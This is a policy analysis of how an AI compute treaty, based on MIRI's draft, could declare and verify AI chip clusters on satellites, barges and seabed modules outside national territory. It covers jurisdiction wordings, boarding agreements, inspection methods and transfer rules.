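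Dimech, Tepper and colleagues (2024), writing from Australia's safeguards office, which would have to apply the rules, say in *International transfer and operation of floating nuclear power plants* that there is "no single simple solution". Australia's agreements with its nuclear trading partners also impose requirements separate from the IAEA's.

*A Nuclear Odyssey at Sea* (Kwong and Dalton 2026) warns that important issues could be overlooked because responsibility is divided among regulators, shipbuilders, operators and many others. It recommends deliberately giving some of these groups overlapping responsibilities. The same approach would suit data centers. If two states declared the same barge, the treaty body would only need to match the serial numbers to identify the duplicate, which is much easier than dealing with a barge that no state declared.

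In August 2026 the IAEA launched ATLAS, an initiative on civilian nuclear technology at sea, but by December it had not proposed a rule. The IAEA promises a "comprehensive framework" in its *International Ministerial Event to Launch the ATLAS Initiative* (2026), which lists safeguards and legal questions among the challenges. Six project groups were due to begin work in 2026, and WNTI's *International High-level Forum on the ATLAS Launch* (2026) lists one on the legal and regulatory framework.

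World Nuclear News' *Multinational support for ATLAS maritime nuclear initiative* (2026) lists the 26 countries that signed a statement of support at the initiative's launch. Russia, which runs the only floating nuclear plant, did not sign, nor did the four African countries in talks with Rosatom. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have the largest ship registries, are also absent from the list.

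### Consent to board within two hours

Boarding a foreign ship normally requires the flag state's consent, even if that state has not joined the treaty. The United States partly solved this problem for weapons cargo in 2004.

In 2003, the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which countries cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. It then negotiated ship-boarding agreements with Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, and later with eight other states. The State Department says it modeled the agreements on earlier ones against drug smuggling.

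If the US Navy suspects that a Liberian ship in international waters is carrying parts for a nuclear weapon, American officials can ask Liberia, under an agreement between the two countries, to confirm that the ship is on its register and to authorize a boarding. Liberia can also authorize a search and, if necessary, the detention of the ship and its cargo. Liberia decides each case separately, but if it doesn't answer within two hours, the Americans may treat its silence as consent, according to the Arms Control Association. The agreement with Panama has the same time limit. Both agreements are reciprocal, so Liberia and Panama can also ask to board American ships, the association says.

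Two hours is very fast for arms control. MIRI's draft would give a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. A barge towed at five knots would move only 10 nautical miles in two hours, and its crew would have trouble throwing thousands of chips overboard unseen. But they could erase an AI model in that time, so inspectors who boarded could establish what hardware was there more reliably than how the operator had used it.

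The agreements covered more than 50% of the world's commercial fleet, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004). That figure counts other countries in the initiative as well as the three open registries.

Boarding agreements would be useful for an AI treaty because a flag state could agree to boardings without joining the treaty. Liberia, for example, would not have to ban anything or count any chips. It would only have to allow a boarding when it consented to the request or did not answer within two hours.

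The existing agreements can't do this, because they cover weapons-related cargo and AI chips are ordinary commercial goods. They also require suspicion about a particular ship, so they couldn't support routine inspections. And they are bilateral agreements with the United States. If China were also a leading member of an AI treaty, it would probably want the same right, and a flag state might hesitate to grant it to both countries.

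The initiative's success is hard to judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* notes that the initiative has no secretariat and that early critics doubted whether anyone could measure its effectiveness. Its best-known success didn't depend on a boarding agreement. The BBC China flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, so Germany had no flag-state jurisdiction over it, but the ship's owner was German. In October 2003 the owner diverted the ship to Italy at the German government's request, and inspectors found centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear program on board.

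### How little practice there has been

Governments have rarely had to rely on these clauses in a dispute. Nuclear material and chemical plants seldom leave national territory, and when they do, a government usually controls them. An AI treaty would more often deal with private companies, whose chips have many legitimate uses and may need replacing within a few years.

Nearly all the reactors that have crossed the high seas since the 1950s were in the submarines and warships of states with nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige those states to accept safeguards. The treaty's other members may withdraw nuclear material from normal safeguards to propel military vessels. Australia plans to acquire nuclear submarines and Brazil is building one, so both have had to negotiate special arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. If an AI treaty had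 a similar exemption for military ships, a navy could use it to keep a computing barge out of routine inspections.

Arms control treaties offer even less precedent for objects in orbit. The Soviet Union launched more than 30 satellites with nuclear reactors, and the United States launched one. All of them belonged to governments with nuclear weapons, so the IAEA never had to work out whose safeguards agreement applied to a reactor in space. No arms control treaty has a procedure for declaring or inspecting private hardware in orbit.

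## Checking a declaration for a facility that is hard to visit

Suppose a government declares a satellite with 72 AI chips and says it uses them only for inference. Other governments would want to know whether the satellite exists, whether those 72 chips are aboard, and what the chips are computing. Inspectors could investigate all three questions at once in a building, but each requires separate evidence when the chips are in orbit.

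### What outsiders can see in orbit

A rocket launch is very hard to hide, and several governments and companies track what it leaves in orbit. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) reports 16,946 satellites and other payloads among 44,964 cataloged objects. Trackers can follow objects about 10 centimeters across, so they could easily follow a satellite the size of Starcloud-1, which carries a single H100. When one rocket releases dozens of small satellites, trackers can tell that they are there, but it can take weeks to work out which satellite belongs to whom.

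People could see the larger computing satellites without a telescope. Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin*, simulated a million satellites in orbits like Starmind's, each with 400 kilowatts of solar panels. The satellites would typically be about as bright as the faintest stars visible to the naked eye, but could be as bright as the stars of the Big Dipper when their panels reflected sunlight straight at an observer. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) predicts that a station with 15 square kilometers of panels would outshine Venus.

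Satellites can also photograph each other. In April 2026 a satellite from the American company Vantor photographed the Hubble Space Telescope from 61.8 kilometers away at a resolution of 4 centimeters, according to PetaPixel's *Satellite Captures Rare View of Hubble Space Telescope on its 36th Birthday* (2026). In *Advanced orbital intelligence with centimeter-level clarity*, Vantor advertises this service for altitudes from 200 to 1,000 kilometers, which covers nearly all of Starmind's approved range. The US Space Force has hired Vantor to track objects of interest, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Vantor to support U.S. Space Force with visual-based tracking*.

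A 70-meter Starmind satellite would be about 1,750 pixels long in such a picture, enough to measure its solar panels, which limit how much computing it can do. Quartz gives the panels' output as 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter, so they must cover about 600 square meters. Even very good space panels turn only about 30% of the roughly 820 kilowatts of sunlight that area receives into electricity, so an outside observer could be confident that the satellite doesn't run on more than about 245 kilowatts for long.

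Observers could compare such measurements with what companies tell regulators. Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), in *Rings in the Sky*, report that SpaceX told the FCC each satellite would have an area of about 800 square meters, including the body and radiators, and later said it might be 1,500. Cowboy Space, another American company, has filed for satellites of 3,870 to 4,800 square meters. At Starmind's output per square meter, panels of that size would produce about a megawatt.

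Heat provides a second estimate, because chips turn practically all their electricity into heat and a satellite can shed it only by radiating it away. By Forethought's figures, a square meter of radiator sheds 866 watts at 40°C and 1,485 watts at 80°C. Tom's Hardware reports that a Starmind satellite has up to 110 square meters of radiators, which would shed about 95 kilowatts at the lower temperature and 163 at the higher one. An infrared camera that could measure the radiators' temperature would give a rough idea of how much power the chips were using.

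To tell whether a satellite's chips are running, a thermal camera would have to be sharp enough to distinguish the radiators from the solar panels. When the chips are idle, the panels deliver less electricity and get warmer, so the satellite as a whole gives off about the same amount of heat.

None of this shows which chips a satellite carries. Notebookcheck reports that a Starmind satellite can take AI chips from any manufacturer. The same satellite could hold from about 120 to 1,800 H100-equivalents, depending on which chips SpaceX installs. The satellite's shape gives some hint of its purpose, since TechSpot notes that the design lacks the large antennas of a Starlink broadband satellite. But a satellite with large antennas may carry AI chips too. Forethought's figures for the newest Starlink design imply about 50 kilowatts of solar power, three times what 16 H100s need.

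### Article XII stops at the Moon

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets member states visit each other's stations, equipment and spacecraft on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. A satellite orbiting the Earth isn't on a celestial body, so its owner doesn't have to admit anyone.

Extending the article to orbit would not help much. Unlike a lunar base, which would presumably have a door and a crew to let visitors in, a computing satellite has no way to admit them. A visitor who took it apart to count the chips could easily break it.

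Huber gives two reasons why the Outer Space Treaty has no procedure for verification in orbit. In 1967 nobody had the technology for it, and inspections on the ground would have exposed secret reconnaissance satellites. In the year before the treaty opened for signature, 48 of 121 orbital launch attempts carried such a satellite. Today the share is about 5%, so governments have less reason to object to inspections on the ground.

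### Substitutes for a visit

National Law Review notes that auditors of a data center in orbit must rely on remote analysis and the operator's own statements. It calls for certification before deployment and for standards that would let hardware report on itself remotely. These two measures are among the six main substitutes for a visit. The ratings below follow Ansari for the methods he covers.

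| Check | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection and sealing before launch | Which chips are aboard | Usable now, but new for computing satellites |
| Chip serial records | Where each chip should be | Near-term |
| Power and traffic data from the satellite | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Usable now for coarse estimates |
| Monitoring at ground stations | How much data goes up and down | Technically simple, but no agreed method |
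| Chips that report on themselves | Which chips are aboard and, eventually, what they run | Needs more research for treaty use |
| Close approach by another satellite | Outside shape and heat | Imaging in use, other sensors on paper |

### Before launch

While the satellite is still on Earth, inspectors can look inside, record the serial numbers, install sensors and seal the housing. Someone would have to stay with the satellite until liftoff, because the inspection is of little use if the owner can open the housing at the launch site.

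A satellite's chip count would stay valid for longer than a count at a data center on land. Chips regularly move in and out of an ordinary data center, so Scher and Thiergart propose joint monitoring of its entrances, which they think could be ready in less than two years. A satellite doesn't need this monitoring because nobody visits it for maintenance. Its chips can fail, but no new ones can be added, at least until robots routinely service satellites in orbit.

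Inspectors may not have time to open every satellite in a large constellation, but they could choose some at random. Huber uses a formula for inspections in orbit that applies equally well to inspections in a factory. If the owner has broken the rules on *D* satellites, and inspectors check a fraction *f* of all the satellites and have a probability *κ* of recognizing a violation on one they check, their chance of finding at least one violation is about 1 − (1 − *κf*)^*D*.

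Suppose inspectors check a random 10% of the satellites and recognize 90% of the violations on those they check. An owner who cheats on five satellites has a 37% chance of getting caught, rising to 85% for 20 satellites and 99% for 50. Random checks would work well against a large undeclared cluster spread over many satellites, but poorly against one satellite carrying a few more chips than declared.

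Inspection before launch can't show how the owner will use the chips. Forethought suggests launching satellites without an AI model aboard and sending the model up later over an encrypted link, to protect it from theft on the ground. An inspector might then find every chip in order but no relevant software to examine. Inspection before launch also misses satellites already in orbit and any that a non-party launches from its own territory.

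### Serial numbers and location checks

Tracking chips from the factory to a declared satellite requires a registry of serial numbers, and existing records are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller companies that investigators could probably identify, but about a million chips might still be unaccounted for.

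A registry lists where a chip should be. A station can check this by sending the chip a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometers from the station. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen stations could do this on land for less than $1 million over several years.

The method might work even better for satellites. If a chip answered that quickly from above Spain, and again from above New Zealand less than an hour later, it would have to be in orbit, unless someone had copied its secret key. But the station would need a direct link to the satellite, because relaying the signal through other satellites adds delay. A treaty body would still not learn what the chip was computing.

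### Power, traffic and ground stations

Satellites already send their operators engineering data, including power and temperature readings. A treaty could require operators to share this data. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent in START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which required each side to share almost all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights. Each side also had to supply playback equipment if the other needed it to interpret the recordings.

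Power data can show that chips are busy, but it is harder to tell what they are computing. According to Ansari, software that looks at power, network traffic and chip activity has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it. Scher and colleagues think that power, heat and bandwidth provide only "some clues" about what a data center is doing.

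The operator could also falsify the data. Sensors installed and sealed by inspectors before launch would make this harder, and other governments could check the reported power use against the size of the satellite's solar panels and the heat it gives off.

Inspectors can visit the ground stations that serve an orbital data center. The Lowy Institute wants operators to publish which stations their orbital data centers depend on, along with the number of satellites and their orbits. The stations would reveal fairly little about SpaceX's Starmind, though. SpaceX's filing includes radio links to the ground, but SpaceNews' *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation* explains that the system relies on lasers to send data to Starlink satellites, which then relay it to Earth. Starmind's data would reach the ground station mixed with ordinary internet traffic, most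 of it encrypted.

Data traffic is also a poor indicator of training. A satellite that trains a model on its own chips keeps nearly all the data on board, so its traffic with the ground could look much like an idle satellite's.

The people who run a satellite data center are on the ground. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six ways to verify AI agreements, and consider the first two relatively simple to set up. Those two should work about as well for a satellite's control center as for a data center on land, because their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

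### Chips that report on themselves

For a satellite already in orbit, the most promising way to check use is to have the chips report it through remote attestation. A chip can sign a statement about its software with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and a treaty body can check the signature from the ground. The H100 already has the basic features for this, since cloud customers want proof that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent.

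Treaty verification is more demanding because large training runs use thousands of chips, and Ansari reports that the protected mode on current AI chips doesn't yet support work spread over several. Such security features may also not withstand tampering by a government that has the chips in its own laboratory.

Self-reporting chips could be harder to tamper with on a satellite than in a building. Many of the attacks Ansari describes require physical possession of the chip, for instance to probe its circuits or disturb its power supply with precisely timed pulses, and the owner can't touch the chip after launch. The remaining dangers are software flaws and anything built into the hardware beforehand, and inspectors could look for both before launch.

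Nobody can fix a chip in orbit if something goes wrong. Ansari notes that some protections are part of the hardware, so the owner has to replace the chip if their encryption becomes outdated. A chip that stops reporting could also be dead, as many would be after a few years in orbit. Since an inspector couldn't go and look, as they would on land, the treaty body would have to decide how many chips can stop reporting before it objects.

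### Sending another satellite

Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, calculates that a small satellite could identify a thermonuclear weapon in orbit from 4 kilometers away in about a week. Natural radiation in space knocks neutrons out of the weapon's uranium, and the satellite would detect them. American, Chinese and Russian satellites have already passed 4 to 10 kilometers from other countries' satellites without causing a serious political crisis.

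Huber's design covers whole constellations. His inspecting satellites would come within about 1.8 kilometers of a target, fire a weak beam of high-energy light at it and look for neutrons. He calculates that 69 of them could check 7,852 Starlink satellites within five years.

Neither design would detect AI chips, which contain no uranium and are made of much the same materials as other electronics. For a data center, a close approach would mostly provide better pictures and heat measurements. Satellites leak some radio noise, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes a radio telescope that picked it up from three Starlink satellites. But detecting this noise is much easier than using it to work out what a shielded chip is computing.

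Close approaches would also require the owner's cooperation, because a satellite can easily move away. Huber thinks a treaty would need inspection quotas, advance notice, a period when the target holds its orbit, and rules for calling off an approach. Sun-synchronous orbits, which many orbital data centers would use, can be especially difficult. His inspector spacecraft save fuel by waiting for their orbits to drift into line with the next target's, and this drift is very slow for sun-synchronous orbits. One group of 61 satellites needed five inspectors, while a typical inspector elsewhere could check 141 satellites. The slow drift would matter less for Starmind, which would put thousands of satellites in each orbital plane.

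### How small a data center can satellites find on land?

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal land-based data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

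Cooling explains most of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

As sites get smaller, other methods weaken at about the same rate. Electricity records can reveal a steady 10-megawatt load, but millions of businesses use as much power as a 100-kilowatt site, and a government that is hiding a data center may control the records. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its owner tries to conceal it. Intelligence agencies, however, may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

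MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is about 600 times lower than what satellite images reliably find, which leaves mainly chip records and human sources.

### On and under the sea

The 10-megawatt figure doesn't apply directly at sea because it depends on cooling equipment. A data center in the water may not need that equipment, since seawater can carry the heat away. Ten megawatts would warm about 2.4 cubic meters of water per second by one degree Celsius, and a moderate current would soon disperse the heat.

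A large platform on the surface is easy to see even if it is hard to visit. The open ocean has few fixed objects, and radar satellites can spot a large steel structure at night and through clouds. Most large commercial ships must also broadcast their identity and position by radio, although a crew can switch the transmitter off and an uncrewed node may not need one. Small nodes are harder to find, especially if most of the structure is under water, as with Panthalassa's.

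Seeing a platform from outside doesn't reveal how many chips it holds, any more than seeing a container of servers on land does. But unlike with a satellite, inspectors can go aboard if the flag state consents. They can then count the chips, attach monitoring devices, and return later if they have doubts.

A data center on the seabed is the hardest of these facilities to see. Even in clear water, ordinary satellite images show nothing below a few tens of meters. Sonar can find a large object on the bottom, but the survey ship has to come fairly close and needs permission to survey in another state's territorial sea.

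Construction and supply would leave more evidence than the finished site. Other governments could watch the ships that install a large underwater data center and the place where its cable comes ashore, and the cable's seller would have records. HiCloud's facility off Shanghai also has a platform above the water.

Inspectors could treat an underwater pod much as they would a satellite, by counting its chips on the dock and putting a tamper-evident seal on it before it goes down. The seal wouldn't have to disrupt the pod's work, since Microsoft's pod off Orkney ran for two years without anyone touching the servers. Someone could later raise the pod and open it, but a good seal would show that it had been opened, and inspectors could ask to have the pod raised if they became suspicious.

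### Are remote places good for hiding chips?

Orbit is a bad place for a government to hide the existence of a data center. A cluster of 100 H100s in an ordinary building may show no outward sign, but on a satellite it would have a launch record, an orbit that anyone can track, and hundreds of square meters of solar panels. It would also cost more. The open sea is a better hiding place than orbit but still worse than a warehouse, except perhaps for very small nodes.

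A state could more plausibly hide a data center on the seabed close to its own coast. It controls the water, the cable landing and the electricity records there, as it would for a secret site on land. The sea gives some added protection from satellite images, but installing the data center would be conspicuous and repairing it would be difficult, so a government with plenty of ordinary buildings would gain little by hiding it under water.

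An owner may be willing to declare a facility but want to hide what it does. Inspectors who distrust the remote data can demand to see the machines if they are on land or on a ship, but for a satellite they have only the sensors and chips launched with it. If these are inadequate, the treaty body can't install better ones, but it can ask the owner to switch the satellite off and measure its heat to check that it is off.

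Satellites launched before a treaty takes effect would be the hardest to check, since nobody would have counted or sealed their chips. This problem would shrink with time in low orbits, where operators design satellites to last only about five years, and inspectors could examine the replacements before launch.

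## Five test cases, and treaty wording that would settle them

Suppose an AI treaty with MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is in force. The United States and Germany have joined it, but Brazil, Liberia and the United Arab Emirates have not. Companies then put covered clusters of chips in five places outside every member's territory:

- An American company owns a constellation of computing satellites. It launched them from Florida, and the United States registered them.
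- An American company launched a computing satellite from Florida and later sold it in orbit to an Emirati company.
- An American company owns and runs a computing barge on the high seas, under Liberia's flag.
- An American company runs computing modules on the seabed 50 nautical miles off Brazil, in Brazil's exclusive economic zone.
- An American and a German run a computing platform on the high seas. It has no flag, and they have declared it an independent state.

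The table shows which state would declare each cluster under three wordings of the duty. The middle one is from Article V of MIRI's draft. The broadest combines phrases from older arms control treaties with a duty based on nationality, and "nationals" here includes companies.

| Facility | "In its territory" | "Within its jurisdiction" | "Under its jurisdiction or control anywhere, or run by its nationals" |
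| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American constellation | Nobody | United States | United States |
| Satellite sold to an Emirati company | Nobody | United States, or the UAE (non-party) | United States, or the UAE (non-party) |
| American barge with a Liberian flag | Nobody | Liberia (non-party) | United States |
| American-run modules off Brazil | Nobody | Brazil (non-party) | United States |
| Platform with no flag | Nobody | Probably nobody | United States and Germany |

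A treaty can't bind a non-party, so a cell that names only Brazil or Liberia means that no state has to declare anything.

### Where each wording fails

The territorial wording fails in all five cases because orbit, the high seas and Brazil's economic zone are not part of any state's territory. All five clusters could therefore stay off the register without anyone breaking the treaty. Negotiators could easily miss this, because the wording works for today's offshore data centers, which are in port or close to the coast.

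The wording "within its jurisdiction" settles the constellation case, since the state of registry keeps jurisdiction over its satellites. It also requires the United States to declare the satellite it registered before the sale. But the Netherlands has claimed jurisdiction over satellites that it neither launched nor registered, and the American government could cite that precedent to argue that jurisdiction passed to the UAE with the command codes. Each government could then leave the declaration to the other, and the UAE has no duty to make one. Even if the United States accepted the duty, it could report only what the seller knew on the day of the sale.

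In the cases of the barge and the seabed modules, the state with jurisdiction is outside the treaty. The barge is arguably within American jurisdiction because its owner is. But a government that didn't want to declare it would point out that MIRI's Article V, on declarations, covers only clusters, while Article IV, on training, expressly covers "any entity within its jurisdiction". That government would have an even better excuse for not declaring the modules, because Brazil claims the right to authorize every installation in its zone.

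The platform's claim to statehood has no legal basis, and a successful claim would only make it another state outside the treaty. Because the platform has no flag, no state has jurisdiction over it as a place. A navy could probably stop and search it if it counted as a ship, but the right to board it would not oblige the navy's state to declare it.

The broadest wording makes the United States responsible for declaring the barge and the modules. Checking the declaration would still be difficult, because American inspectors would need cooperation from Liberia or Brazil. The same wording requires both the United States and Germany to declare the flagless platform, so each government could wait for the other to act. If both of the platform's operators came from states outside the treaty, no state would have to declare it under any of the three wordings.

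The phrase "run by its nationals" also leaves a gap, because an American company could own the barge and hire a manager from a non-party to run it, which is an ordinary arrangement in shipping. Adding "owned" would close the gap but could cover far too much. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) reports that Gulf investors bought an estimated $15 billion to $17 billion of shares when SpaceX went public, and nobody would expect Kuwait or Oman to declare Starmind because of those shares. "Majority-owned" would be a workable compromise.

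No version of the phrase helps with the sold satellite, because an Emirati company owns and runs it and the American government has lost control of it. A treaty would have to deal with such a sale before it happens.

### An order of responsibility

The simplest repair is a fixed list that skips non-parties. One party would declare each covered cluster, wherever it was, and that party would be the first of these states to have joined the treaty:

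1. the state whose land, internal waters or territorial sea the cluster is in
2. the coastal state, if the cluster is on an installation under its jurisdiction
3. the flag state of the ship, or the state of registry of the satellite
4. the state of the company or person that operates the chips
5. the state of the majority owner
6. the party that last declared the chips

The operator's state would also have to give the declaring party the information it needed. If no declaration arrived within 30 days, the operator's state would have to file one itself and leave any dispute about the list until afterward. If there were two operators from different parties, both states would file until they agreed which of them should.

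Under this rule, the United States, as the state of registry, declares the constellation. As the operator's state, it also declares the barge and the modules, because the list skips Liberia and Brazil. The United States and Germany both declare the flagless platform at first. The United States remains responsible for the sold satellite, either as the state of registry or, if the UAE managed to take over the registration, as the party that last declared the chips.

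The operator's state seems better as a permanent backup than as the first state required to declare, because a company can reincorporate elsewhere and outsiders often can't tell who the operator is. A flag or registration is easier to look up, and a host state or flag state can let inspectors in. Putting the operator's state first would still be reasonable, since it can summon the company's managers and fine them, and it usually has the easiest access to the facts. Space law already leans toward the operator's state, as Project DISCO, a technology policy site, points out.

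"Operator" needs a definition too. Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services. Under that definition, a satellite could have two operators if one company steers it and another runs the server aboard. A treaty about computing should define the operator as whoever can start and stop work on the chips.

American export law already assigns responsible countries to things outside any country's territory. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers most US export controls, added a note about launch platforms in international waters because it expected launches from floating platforms to become more common. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS, DDTC Publish a Series of Rules* (2024), sending goods to such a platform counts as exporting them to the country or countries that own, control or operate it. Cassidy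 Levy Kent's *BIS, DDTC Issue New Rules for Space-Related Export Controls* describes the operating country slightly differently, as the one on whose behalf someone operates the platform.

The note would identify a country even for a platform with no flag, but it can identify several. That does little harm in export control, because the exporter can follow the strictest of the rules. But a declaration has to come from one state, so a treaty would have to add a ranking of those countries.

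The Bureau of Industry and Security's older rule on foreign ships in port, *Restrictions on certain exports*, also covers ships under construction. It requires a supplier to consider both the country where the ship is located and the country where it is registered or will be registered. Similar wording in a treaty could settle who declares a data barge before it leaves the shipyard.

### A declaration before launch

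LaRivee and Petit point out that the UN left launching states to work out the ownership and governance of space infrastructure among themselves. An AI treaty could require them to reach an agreement before launch. All the launching states that had joined the treaty would sign a joint statement listing the number, type and serial numbers of the chips, the name of the operator, and the party that would file later updates.

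The launch statement would be most useful for the satellite that is later sold. Since nobody can currently add chips to a satellite in orbit, the number in the statement would remain an upper limit on what was aboard, whoever owned the satellite afterward. Even if the UAE refused to report anything, the treaty's members would still know that the satellite had at most, say, 72 chips of a certain model.

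Joint declarations make less sense once the satellite is in orbit. A state that only provided the launch site has no new information to report, and if joint declarations continued, the United States would have to cosign quarterly reports for every foreign satellite launched on a SpaceX rocket. Updates should therefore come from a single party.

The proposal does not help with the barge, the modules or the platform. The nearest equivalent for data centers at sea would be to count the chips before they leave the dock.

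### Banning moves to a non-party's flag or registry

MIRI's draft has a presumption against selling or transferring AI chips to non-parties, but it doesn't define "transfer". American law has better wording. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* treats some changes in a satellite's registration, control or ownership as exports. The rule for military equipment is broader. Under that rule, according to CustomsMobile's *Special controls on vessels, aircraft and satellites*, giving a foreign person the registration or control of a listed aircraft, vessel or satellite is an export that needs approval, whether it is in the United States or abroad.

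A treaty could borrow from both and define a transfer as any change in the ownership, control, operator, flag or registry of AI chips, or of the ship, platform or satellite that carries them, wherever they are. The American seller would need the technical body's approval before handing over the command codes, with a presumption against approval. The American barge owner couldn't switch the barge to Liberia's flag. Liberia and the UAE would have no new obligations, because the ban would bind companies in the United States.

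To work, the ban would have to cover the sale of the company as well as the sale of the satellite. Otherwise, an Emirati buyer could get the satellite by acquiring the American firm. The ban would also need a deadline for barges that already flew a non-party's flag when the treaty took effect. By then, their owners would have to either change flags or accept permanent inspection.

Renting is harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues would let customers in non-party states rent chips located in member states, because those chips would stay under monitoring, though they mention a ban on renting as a possible further step. That argument is weaker for a satellite, where monitoring is much less reliable. An Emirati customer that rented every chip on an American satellite would get most of what it wanted from a purchase.

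A strict ban would also be hard on the open registries, which have a large share of the world's ships and might not want to join an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues describe a useful precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Liberia could make a similar agreement for data barges, accepting routine inspections without joining the treaty. In return, members would let their companies use its flag, and the registration fees would give Liberia a commercial reason to agree.

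### Following the chips from the factory

In MIRI's draft, the technical body tracks new chips until someone installs them in a declared cluster. A stronger rule would require tracking until the chips' certified destruction and make one party responsible for each chip at all times. Responsibility would pass to another party only when that party confirmed it had received the chip.

The UAE couldn't sign for the satellite's chips, so they would stay on the American register. The same would be true of the barge, the modules and the flagless platform if their chips had ever been declared. Nobody would have to decide whether the platform was a ship, an installation or a would-be state.

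Drafters should not copy export law here unchanged. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, launches don't count as exports or transfers, so a chip registry that recorded only exports and transfers would have no entry for a satellite's launch.

Vishal Sharma's remedy in JURIST also tries to make location irrelevant. He wants rules that apply to "what systems do, not where they are physically located", with monitoring software built into the hardware to prove compliance in real time. The aim is sensible, but a treaty binds its member states, so some state would still have to explain why a chip had stopped reporting. Sharma also asks the United Nations to designate bands of orbit as "International Data Commons", which no single country or company could control. That wouldn't help decide which state must declare a data center, since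 a satellite in a protected band would keep the same registry and operator.

The technology Sharma wants is also far off. Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms treaties need most, such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature. A register of serial numbers and receipts doesn't depend on any of them.

Its weakness is that it wouldn't cover chips that disappeared before the treaty began, or chips made in a non-party state. If a non-party's company built a barge entirely with such chips, it would have nothing on the register.

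### A duty on developers

The European Union's AI Act suggests a way to cover even that barge. The act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its duties can also cover training done outside the EU. According to a recital, developers must respect EU copyright policy wherever the training took place.

According to Ansari, developers who train a model with more than 10^25 operations have extra duties, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold.

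An AI treaty could likewise require anyone who wants to offer a model in a member state to declare every cluster that trained it or runs it, including clusters in orbit and at sea. The barge's Liberian flag would be irrelevant, and the Emirati company would have to declare its satellite if it wanted German customers. None of the other remedies puts pressure on a company from a non-party state that uses its own hardware.

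But the lever works only on developers who want those customers. A developer could keep its model for internal use or sell it only in states outside the treaty, and a government laboratory might not sell anything. This is a serious weakness for a treaty like MIRI's, which is meant to stop dangerous models before anyone finishes training them. The lever would also miss clusters that sit idle or do other work.

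The EU's threshold is also too high for this purpose, at 1,000 times the level at which MIRI's draft requires a report. A satellite with 120 H100-equivalents, running at the speed MIRI assumes, would need about two years and eight months to reach the EU's threshold. Enforcement also depends on developers being honest. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own computing figures, and none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

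A developer duty would therefore work best as a cross-check on states' declarations. If a company told German regulators that it had trained a model on a particular cluster, and no state had declared that cluster, the treaty body would know to ask about it.

### The "digital flag state"

Joseph Yaffe, the chief operating and legal officer of Aetherflux, which is working on orbital computing, argues for a different rule in Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026). He says a satellite should carry its country's law with it, as a ship does. A satellite licensed in the United States would count as American soil for data privacy and export control. Other countries' data laws would apply only when data passed through a ground station, and a satellite's passage over a country would have no legal effect.

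Yaffe wants to solve a problem outside arms control. Banks and hospitals worry that data might count as exported each time a satellite crosses a border. If a treaty adopted the same idea for declarations, the American constellation's satellites would count as American territory, so even the territorial wording would cover them.

Applying Yaffe's rule to declarations would make the other satellite case worse. Under that rule, data in orbit is subject only to the law of the satellite's flag state until it returns to Earth. A company could then put its chips beyond the treaty by registering the satellite in a state that hasn't joined, and its home government would lose the right to ask about them. The Liberian barge already poses this problem at sea. A smaller difficulty is that the state that licenses a satellite isn't always the one that registers it.

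Under the proposal, operators would get the flag's protection only if they proved cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware, and that part would be worth keeping. Once the technology was good enough, members of an AI treaty could require a similar proof before registering any computing satellite. The operator's state should keep its own duty alongside the registry's.

### Would states count the same chips twice?

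Under the broadest wording, two states would declare some of the same data centers, mostly ones on land. According to Synergy Research Group figures cited by Richardson and colleagues, 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Richardson and colleagues estimate from investment that American companies operate about 48% of the rest. If all the host states had joined the treaty, and every host state and operator's state declared everything it could, about 22% of the world's capacity would appear on both the American list and another country's.

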